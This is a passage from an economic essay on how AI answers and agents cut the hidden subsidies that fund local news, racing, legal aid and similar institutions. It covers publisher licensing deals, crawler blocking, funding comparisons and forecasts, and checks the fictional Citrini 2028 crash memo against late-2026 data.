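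The four American contracts are worth at most about $136 million a year, or 40 cents per American, shared by three companies. News Corp's figure also covers papers in Britain and Australia. Amazon's $20 million is less than 1 per cent of The New York Times's revenue, so the paper can fairly easily resist Amazon's influence over its reporting, but the deal also pays for little of the newsroom.

A study by Courtney Radsch and Karina Montoya for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, describes who gets paid when AI companies license content. It draws on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing start-ups. The top tier consists of confidential deals between large AI companies and well-known publishers, mostly ones able to sue. The second tier consists of intermediaries, such as TollBit and Cloudflare, which sell tools to detect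 AI crawlers (programs that copy web pages) and charge them. Local newspapers, regional broadcasters, indigenous and ethnic media and non-English outlets are at the bottom, and Radsch's summary of the study for Brookings, *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), describes them as effectively absent from the market.

Deals with AI companies have not protected publishers' traffic. In TollBit's data, the share of AI users who clicked through to publishers with deals fell from 8.8 per cent to 1.3 per cent during 2025, while the share for publishers without deals fell from 0.8 per cent to 0.27 per cent. Radsch concludes that the advantage of having a deal has essentially disappeared. Publishers with deals still had nearly five times the click rate of the others at the end of the year, but both rates were too low to bring many readers.

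Apple's new payments will also reach some local papers. Its first partners for Siri AI include The Arizona Republic and The Tennessean, which belong to the national chain USA Today Co., according to Scire (2026), *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers*. Apple will reportedly pay each publisher based on how much it uses their work. When Scire asked Siri for the weekend's news, Siri gave no links for its three top stories.

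Paying publishers by use rewards popular subjects. If a publisher earned one cent each time an answer drew on an article, 500,000 answers drawing on a story about a film star would bring in $5,000. Answers to 40 residents who asked about a sewer contract would bring in 40 cents, even though the sewer story could save the town a great deal of money.

### Google, settlements and lawsuits

Google started later than OpenAI, announcing a paid pilot in December 2025 with a small group of publishers, including the Guardian, Der Spiegel and The Washington Post, to test AI features in Google News. It has since signed CNN and Reach, a British company that owns many regional papers. Publishers have bargained with Google from a weak position, because in June 2026 they still couldn't keep their work out of its AI answers without damaging their place in search, according to Radsch.

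The largest AI copyright settlement went to book authors and publishers. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay them $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. The claim concerned pirated copies, and the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. The settlement is therefore a poor guide to what newspapers could win for articles on open websites.

News companies continue to sue AI companies. More than 30 American owners of local newspapers, with 400 titles between them, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft. A lawsuit can lead to a contract, as it did when the Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its case by signing a partnership with OpenAI. Small publishers that can't afford years of litigation are less able to use that threat. According to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026), Anthropic signed its first paid agreement with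 a news organisation, the Associated Press, in November 2026.

### Blocking AI crawlers

A publisher that gets no offer can refuse access, usually by naming the crawlers it wants to keep out in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore the file, and the share that do rose from 3.3 per cent to 12.9 per cent in six months, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*.

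Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied how blocking AI crawlers affected readership at 30 large American newspaper sites. Most of the sites blocked the crawlers, at different dates from mid-2023, and the study compared each of these with sites that had not yet done so or never did. Weekly visits fell by about 7 per cent in the six weeks after blocking. To check that the missing visitors weren't just the crawlers, Zhao and Berman repeated the comparison using browsing records from a panel of American households. The fall was about the same size, but the panel is small and the estimate is compatible with a range from a 14 per cent fall to a 2 per cent rise.

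Zhao and Berman favour the explanation that chatbots mentioned newspapers that blocked AI crawlers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. That is possible, but a 7 per cent loss is a lot to attribute to it, because chatbots sent publishers very few readers before May 2024, when the study's main period ends. The loss was clear only among the 50 largest sites, absent among those ranked 101 to 500, and no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. The study gives little reason to expect blocking to harm or help a small local paper, and it predates most of today's AI search.

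### Charging them instead

"AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem" argues that a website does better to charge AI agents a toll than to block them. "Lemons" refers to George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price. Suppose advertisers pay $20 per thousand human visits, and agents make 200 of a site's 1,000 visits. Advertisers who can't tell the agents from the humans will pay $16 for the thousand. If the site blocks the agents, it still earns $16 from the 800 human visits. If it instead charges agents one cent per visit, it earns another $2 and can tell advertisers which visits are human.

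A toll on AI agents can fund news only if the agents pay it instead of disguising themselves as human readers or going elsewhere. If ten sites report the same fact, competition between them would push its price towards zero. A site with an exclusive report avoids that competition only until another site repeats the report.

Price's figures suggest that publishers could earn a nontrivial income from crawling fees. OpenAI's crawlers copied about 1,700 publisher pages for each visitor they sent, so a fee of a tenth of a cent per page would bring in $1.70 for each visitor sent, whereas Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's advertising rates imply only one to three cents per page view. In 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default and offering a paid option, but a crawler's owner still has to agree to pay. With tiny payments and thousands of sellers, most of the work is counting uses and collecting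 the money.

Collective licences are meant to solve that. The Internet Licensing Collective sells one licence to the work of all its members, large or small. Yahoo became its first customer in November 2026, for its AI search engine Scout (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). Yahoo pays an undisclosed fee tied to revenue. Each publisher's share depends on how much of its work an answer uses and whether the answer credits it, so a page used only to check a fact may earn less than one the answer relies on (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*).

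Mather Economics, a firm that advises publishers, modelled what publishers' work contributes and estimated that such licences could be worth 15 to 35 per cent of AI companies' revenue. The collective has to persuade companies far larger than Yahoo to pay that much. If a customer paid $10 million and 2,000 publishers shared it equally, each would get $5,000.

The collective's advantage is that small publishers can join. ProMarket's *Content licensing agreements will concentrate markets without standardized access* (2025) warns that separate deals favour the largest owners of content and the AI companies rich enough to pay them. Radsch would go beyond voluntary licences to a system in which the law sets the rate and publishers can opt out to bargain alone. The Open Markets Institute also wants rules that guarantee local outlets a share, and cites the Australian and Canadian laws as proof that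 collective bargaining works. In Netanel's history of the two laws, Meta walked away from both, which is a better argument for a compulsory rate than for bargaining.

### How the sums compare

Dividing each source of funding by population allows comparison between countries of different sizes. The figures are approximate, and the American broadcasting money also paid for programmes other than news.

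| Source | Yearly amount | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of rehiring 40,000 US newspaper journalists | $4bn | $12 |
| Norway's press subsidy | about $40m | $7 |
| Australian platform deals, first year | about $150m | $6 |
| Google's Canadian fund | about $72m | $1.80 |
| Corporation for Public Broadcasting, until 2025 | $535m | $1.60 |
| US non-profit newsrooms, all income | about $500m | $1.50 |
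| AI licences of News Corp, The New York Times and People Inc. | up to $136m | 40 cents |

Norway's subsidy is the only one of these that is sizeable, reaches small towns well and has lasted a long time. The Australian deals were nearly as large, but one of the two payers left after three years. Non-profit newsrooms do the most accountability reporting per dollar, and their total income would have to grow eightfold to cover the amount in the table's first row. Subscriptions bring in more money than everything in the table, but they mostly support national papers and a few big-city ones.

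### Who should pay

Netanel proposes taxing digital advertising instead of trying to sell news to platforms. A 2.5 per cent tax on US digital advertising revenue, exempting companies with less than 5 per cent of the market, would in practice fall on Google, Meta and Amazon. Based on their 2023 revenue, it would raise about $3.4 billion a year, or $10 per person, which is most of the $4 billion. Bloch-Wehba proposes a National Journalism Foundation that would choose projects partly by peer review, as the National Science Foundation does for research.

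Opponents fear that journalists who depend on the state will criticise it less. Bloch-Wehba takes this seriously, since many journalists see their work as opposition to the powerful, and Netanel expects many Americans to share the fear. The economists Rafael Di Tella and Ignacio Franceschelli found that leading Argentine newspapers gave less front-page space to government corruption scandals in months when the government bought more advertising from them. But Netanel cites research in which public media in established democracies were more independent and more critical of dominant policies than commercial news organisations.

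Both findings can be true because the money reached the newsrooms in different ways. An Argentine official could decide each month which paper got advertising. Public broadcasters usually have a budget fixed for several years and a board that separates them from ministers, and a formula sets the grants to Norwegian newspapers. The American case adds a different danger, since Congress could close the stations' funder without telling any station what to broadcast. Bloch-Wehba replies to critics of state money that depending on platforms is no safer for a newspaper that has to report on them.

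Others expect AI to increase the demand for reporting. Radsch argues that publishers have more leverage than they use, because AI companies would suffer from the decline in sources that Peyronnet modelled. This fits Apple's stated reason for its payments, which is that they make Siri's answers more timely and accurate. Zhao and Berman found that editorial jobs made up a larger share of publishers' job advertisements after ChatGPT's launch. But that share could rise even if publishers were hiring less overall, and the data mostly describe large publishers.

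AI companies' demand for reporting may grow without their payments for it growing too. Copyright protects an article's wording but not its facts, so an AI company can often use a reporter's findings without a licence if it puts them in new words. AI companies also want answers to questions that many people ask, and few of those are about local matters such as one town's sewers.

AI could do more for local reporting by making it cheaper. Suppose a reporter's day at a council meeting costs $400, and a recording, an automatic transcript and two phone calls bring that down to $100. A town of 8,000 households whose subscriptions raise $48,000 could then cover 480 meetings a year instead of 120. Transcripts would still miss some important stories, though. Reporters exposed officials' salaries in Bell, California, by asking the city for their contracts.

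## Forecasting which institutions will lose funding

Cheaper reporting helps a town only while someone can still pay a reporter. How long that income lasts depends on how it reaches the newsroom. The same is true of racing, legal aid and the other institutions funded by market frictions. Five questions, based on what happened in each case, give a rough forecast.

### Five questions about the money

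How quickly an institution loses funding depends partly on which term of F = V × m × s AI reduces. AI answers reduce V, the volume of trade, by keeping readers away from websites. An agent that compares bookmakers' odds reduces m, the margin. A law firm reduces s, the share passed on, if it gives software the contract reviews that used to train its juniors and keeps the fee. V and m usually fall gradually, because customers change their habits one by one, but a firm's partners can cut s at a single meeting.

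An institution's funding also depends on whether a rival can sell the same service without funding the institution. Craigslist could sell classified ads without funding a newspaper, and newspapers lost 68 per cent of their classified revenue in nine years. No rival can undercut the takeout inside a racetrack's own betting pool, so the track loses money only when bettors leave the pool.

A law or a monopoly may also protect the margin. The US telephone subsidy outlived AT&T's monopoly because the FCC could charge every new competitor. But legislators can withdraw funding they once protected. In 2025, Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasters.

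The forecast also depends on who gets the saved money. If it goes to a company that a legislature can tax, the legislature may recover some of it, which is the idea behind Australia's 2.5 per cent levy on platforms' advertising revenue. Money that thousands of households save through lower prices is much harder to collect.

The final question is whether anyone has already tried a replacement, and how much it raised. American non-profit newsrooms bring in about $1.50 per resident a year, while rehiring the journalists that newspapers have lost would cost $12 per resident a year.

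An institution is most exposed when a rival can avoid its cost and no law makes the rival pay. Where the savings go and how large any replacement is affect how much money could come back, but not how fast the old income disappears. All five questions come from cases whose outcomes were already clear, so we should expect them to fit those cases. Predictions about the next ten years will test them properly.

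### Ratings for nine institutions

No published study rates these institutions side by side, so the ratings below are inferences from the cases. They describe the effect of AI alone over about ten years, which a recession or a new law could easily outweigh. High confidence means researchers have already measured losses from AI, medium means there are early signs of losses, and low means the rating depends on a model or reasoning.

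| Institution | What AI reduces | What protects the income | Direction and likely speed | Confidence | What would change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local news | V: fewer visits | Very little | Down, within 1–3 years | High | Search referrals hold steady for a year, or a law makes AI companies pay |
| Reference sites | V: fewer readers, so fewer contributors | Volunteers and donors | Down; already falling at Stack Overflow, 5–10 years at Wikipedia | Medium | New editors keep arriving at the same rate while visits fall |
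| British racing | m: better odds for bettors | A 10% levy; bookmakers' limits on winning customers | Slightly down, after 5 years or more | Low | Bookmakers' margins fall two years running |
| US racing | V: casual bettors leave the pools | The takeout; casino money | Down, over 3–10 years | Medium | Casual betting grows for a full year at tracks that slow the computer teams |
| Small-client advice | The adviser's costs | Licensing and clients' trust | Up, over 3–5 years | Low | Firms cut their costs but still turn small clients away |
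| Professional training | V and s: less junior work to bill, less reason to teach | Nothing that obliges firms to train | Down, over 2–5 years | Low | Firms that use AI heavily keep hiring as many beginners |
| Legal aid from client accounts | V: fewer deposits too small to earn interest for the client | State programmes' rules and reserves | Down, over 5–10 years | Low | Separate client accounts stay expensive to run |
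| Dormant assets | V: more owners found | Owners' lack of interest in small sums | Down, over 5–10 years | Medium | Owners still reclaim less than a tenth of the money in five years' time |
| Investment research | The cost of each report | Listing rules on London's AIM market | Up for small companies, over 2–5 years | Low | Companies that lost all their analysts still have no independent forecasts |

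Local news does worst because almost nothing protects it, although a legislature could tax the part of its loss that goes to Google.

Financial advice for small clients and investment research are the only two services likely to gain. AI lowers the cost of providing both, and both had already lost most of their hidden subsidy. Advice lost it when Britain banned commission, and research lost it when Europe unbundled research from trading fees in 2018.

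Professional training has the widest range of outcomes because, in Garicano and Rayo's model, AI can make it either more or less profitable. The outcome for British racing is uncertain because bookmakers' margins have risen so far.

### From lost searches to lost reporters

The local-news rating covers anything from a small cut to a collapse, and a worked example narrows it. A hypothetical city newspaper earns $8 million a year. Its website gets 100 million page views a year and earns $2 million from them, at $20 per thousand, about the middle of Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's range. Another $2 million comes from 20,000 digital subscribers who pay $100 each, and $4 million comes from the printed paper and other sources. The newsroom costs $2 million, enough for 20 journalists at $100,000 each.

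Search supplies 12 per cent of the page views, as it did for North American publishers in Chartbeat's figures for the third quarter of 2026. A quarter of the subscribers leave each year, and 5,000 new ones replace them. The low and high cases then use different assumptions:

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | |
| Fall in search visits over two years | 20% | 64% (40% a year) |
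| Further pages each search visitor reads | None | Half a page on average |
| New subscribers who arrive through search | 10% | 25% |
| Who absorbs the loss | Every department, in proportion | The newsroom alone |
| **Results, per year** | | |
| Lost advertising | $48,000 | $230,000 |
| Lost subscriptions | $40,000 | $320,000 |
| Total, as a share of revenue | 1.1% | 6.9% |
| Cut to the newsroom | $22,000 | $550,000 |
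| Journalists lost, out of 20 | 0.2 | 5.5 |

In the high case, the site loses 7.7 million page views from search and another 3.8 million that those visitors would have gone on to read. At 2 cents a view, it loses $230,000. New subscribers from search fall from 1,250 a year to 450, which reduces total new subscribers from 5,000 a year to 4,200. With a quarter of subscribers leaving annually, the list settles at 16,800, where the number leaving each year equals the number joining. That is 3,200 fewer subscribers than before, though only about three-quarters of the loss would appear within five years.

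The number of journalists lost depends on how management distributes the cut. If the paper in the high case spread it over every department, it would lose 1.4 journalists instead of 5.5. If the paper responded as newspapers did to Craigslist, it would cut the politics desk first.

The example covers only search. If the paper's $4 million from print and other sources shrank by 7 per cent a year, it would lose $280,000 in the first year, more than three times the entire low-case loss from search. Licences from AI companies would hardly help a paper of this size, since the $5,000 share in the earlier collective-licence example is about 1 per cent of the high-case loss.

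### A scenario in which friction disappears

The best-known forecast about market friction is Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional investment memo dated June 2028 that looks back on a crash. The firm, founded by James van Geelen, produced it with the investor Alap Shah and called it a scenario rather than a prediction.

In the memo, AI agents run in the background from early 2027 and recheck everything their owners buy. They cancel unused subscriptions and shop around for insurance every year, so insurers lose the 15 to 20 per cent of premiums that came from customers who renewed without comparing prices. The commission for a house buyer's agent in big American cities falls from 2.5–3 per cent to under 1 per cent. (The actual commission stayed at about 2.4 per cent even after the industry changed its rules in 2024.) Food-delivery apps lose the customers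 who opened the same app out of habit.

The agents then avoid the 2 to 3 per cent fee on card purchases by paying with stablecoins, digital tokens that keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. That fee is also a cross-subsidy, because shops pay it and card companies spend part of it on rewards for cardholders. If enough agents stopped using cards, the rewards would shrink even for people without an agent.

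The wider crash comes from layoffs. Companies replace office workers with AI, those workers spend less, and other companies respond to weaker sales by cutting more staff and buying more AI. By June 2028 unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 is 38 per cent below its October 2026 peak.

The memo, published in February 2026, helped push the actual S&P 500 down more than 1 per cent, and shares in large companies it named fell 4 to 8 per cent, according to the CHRO Association's *The blog post that rattled Wall Street*. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio drama about a Martian invasion.

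### Citadel Securities' reply

Within days, Citadel Securities, a large share-dealing firm, published a rebuttal by Frank Flight, which Lichtenberg (2026) summarised in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. According to Flight, advertised jobs for software engineers had risen 11 per cent in a year, and daily use of AI at work was steady. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, and then level off, and AI's ability to improve itself does not make companies adopt it at the same pace. Replacing office workers would also need far more computing power, which would raise its price, and firms would keep workers for any task where the computing cost more than they did.

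Flight mainly argues that total spending need not fall when AI makes a product cheaper, because buyers have money left for other things and owners spend, invest or pay tax on the extra profit. The memo's crash would require wages to collapse and the owners of AI to spend almost nothing.

That is a good argument against a permanent collapse in demand, but a weaker one against a long squeeze on wages. Lichtenberg also reports a counterexample from the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky: the Engels' pause in Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when output per person grew while wages stagnated.

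The dispute matters little to an institution funded by friction. Employers who left newspapers for Craigslist could spend the savings elsewhere, as Flight describes, but the newsrooms still got none of that money. Flight could be right about the economy even if Citrini is right about friction. The limit on computing power is also less of an obstacle to an agent that compares insurance quotes once a year than to one that does a full-time job.

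Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Ghost GDP,' a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, objects that people may pay financial advisers and travel planners for trust and human contact, much of which the memo calls "friction with a friendly face". Client loyalty doesn't show which view is right, because clients may return to the same adviser out of trust or inertia.

### The memo's predictions for late 2026

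Some of the memo's events have dates that have now passed.

| In the memo | In fact |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 close to 8,000 in October | About 7,700 on 29 October; 7,297 on 4 December |
| ServiceNow's shares fall 18% after its October report | They fell 26.5% in a day |
| Fewer than 5.5 million US job openings in October | 7.7 million |
| About 1.7 unemployed people per opening | About 0.9 |
| Job advertisements fall sharply in software, finance and consulting | Finance and professional services led October's openings |
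| Wages fall behind prices | Wages rose 3% in a year and prices 3.7% |
| The ten-year US government bond yield starts falling from 4.3% to 3.2% | 5.02% on 4 December |

ServiceNow, which sells workflow software to large companies, is the memo's most striking success. Its shares fell 26.53 per cent in one day (24/7 Wall St., *ServiceNow (NOW) Leads the Session's Decliners With a 26.53% Drop*, 2026). Revenue had beaten estimates, but slower contract growth worried investors (Moadel, *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target*, 2026). By 17 November the shares had lost 38 per cent, or about $59 billion (Phillips, *ServiceNow Has Lost About $59 Billion in Value in 14 Trading Days*, 2026). The memo's explanation is that customers dismiss staff and cancel their software licences, but a falling share price doesn't show that this happened. Google's parent company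 also fell more than 12 per cent on the same day.

The labour market contradicts the memo. The openings figure comes from ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). The leading industries come from Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026), which also reports that the hiring rate stayed flat. Unemployment fell from 4.5 per cent to 4.0 per cent in the year to November, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The ratio in the table uses the Bureau's count of 6.9 million unemployed people.

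*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force shrank by a million in a year and that pay lagged behind prices, as in the memo. But in the memo, pay falls because displaced professionals crowd into worse jobs. With unemployment this low, inflation is the more likely cause.

The bond prediction runs until early 2027, but yields would have to fall by nearly two percentage points for it to come true. Investors instead expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

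These misses count against the pace the memo predicts and its story about jobs, but they are weak evidence about friction, because most of the memo's friction events happen in 2027. The main exception is its claim that by the end of 2026 agents could plan a whole trip more cheaply than any booking site, but the memo includes no price or sales figure to check. It does include a checkable number for April 2027, when the fictional Mastercard reports that growth in card purchases has slowed from 5.9 to 3.4 per cent. A real slowdown would not confirm the scenario, since a weak economy would have the same effect. A fall in the cards' share of all online payments would be better evidence.

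### Three ways to get the forecast wrong

Declines that began before AI make its effect look larger than it is. If a site's search visits were falling 10 per cent a year before AI answers appeared and fell 25 per cent in the first year after, 75 of every 100 visits remain where the old trend would have left 90, so AI answers explain a fall of about 17 per cent. Comparison groups that AI hasn't reached, such as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's German and French Wikipedia articles, help separate its effect from the earlier trend. Such groups disappear as AI spreads, so later estimates will probably be less reliable.

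A change in the rules can reduce the margin more in a day than agents do in years. In 2017 the five questions would have made European brokers look safe, because no rival was undercutting their research, but a law ended the arrangement in January 2018. A 5 per cent chance each year that legislators will take a legal aid programme's interest adds up to about a 40 per cent chance over ten years. Rules can also act before agents do. In 2022 Britain banned insurers from charging renewing home and motor customers more than new ones, which removed the same loyalty penalty that agents remove in the memo.

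Forecasters also go wrong when they assume that an agent works for the buyer. Sellers may pay the agent's owner for customers, in which case the margin remains. Private gifts like the orchestra's still shrink, but a statutory levy may not. In the earlier racing example, an agent that finds better odds cuts the levy on a £10 bet from 16p to 8p. If the agent sends the bettor to a bookmaker that pays the agent's owner 60p, the levy is still 16p, because it is calculated before the bookmaker deducts its costs. British racing would therefore lose more income if agents served bettors well than if they served bookmakers.
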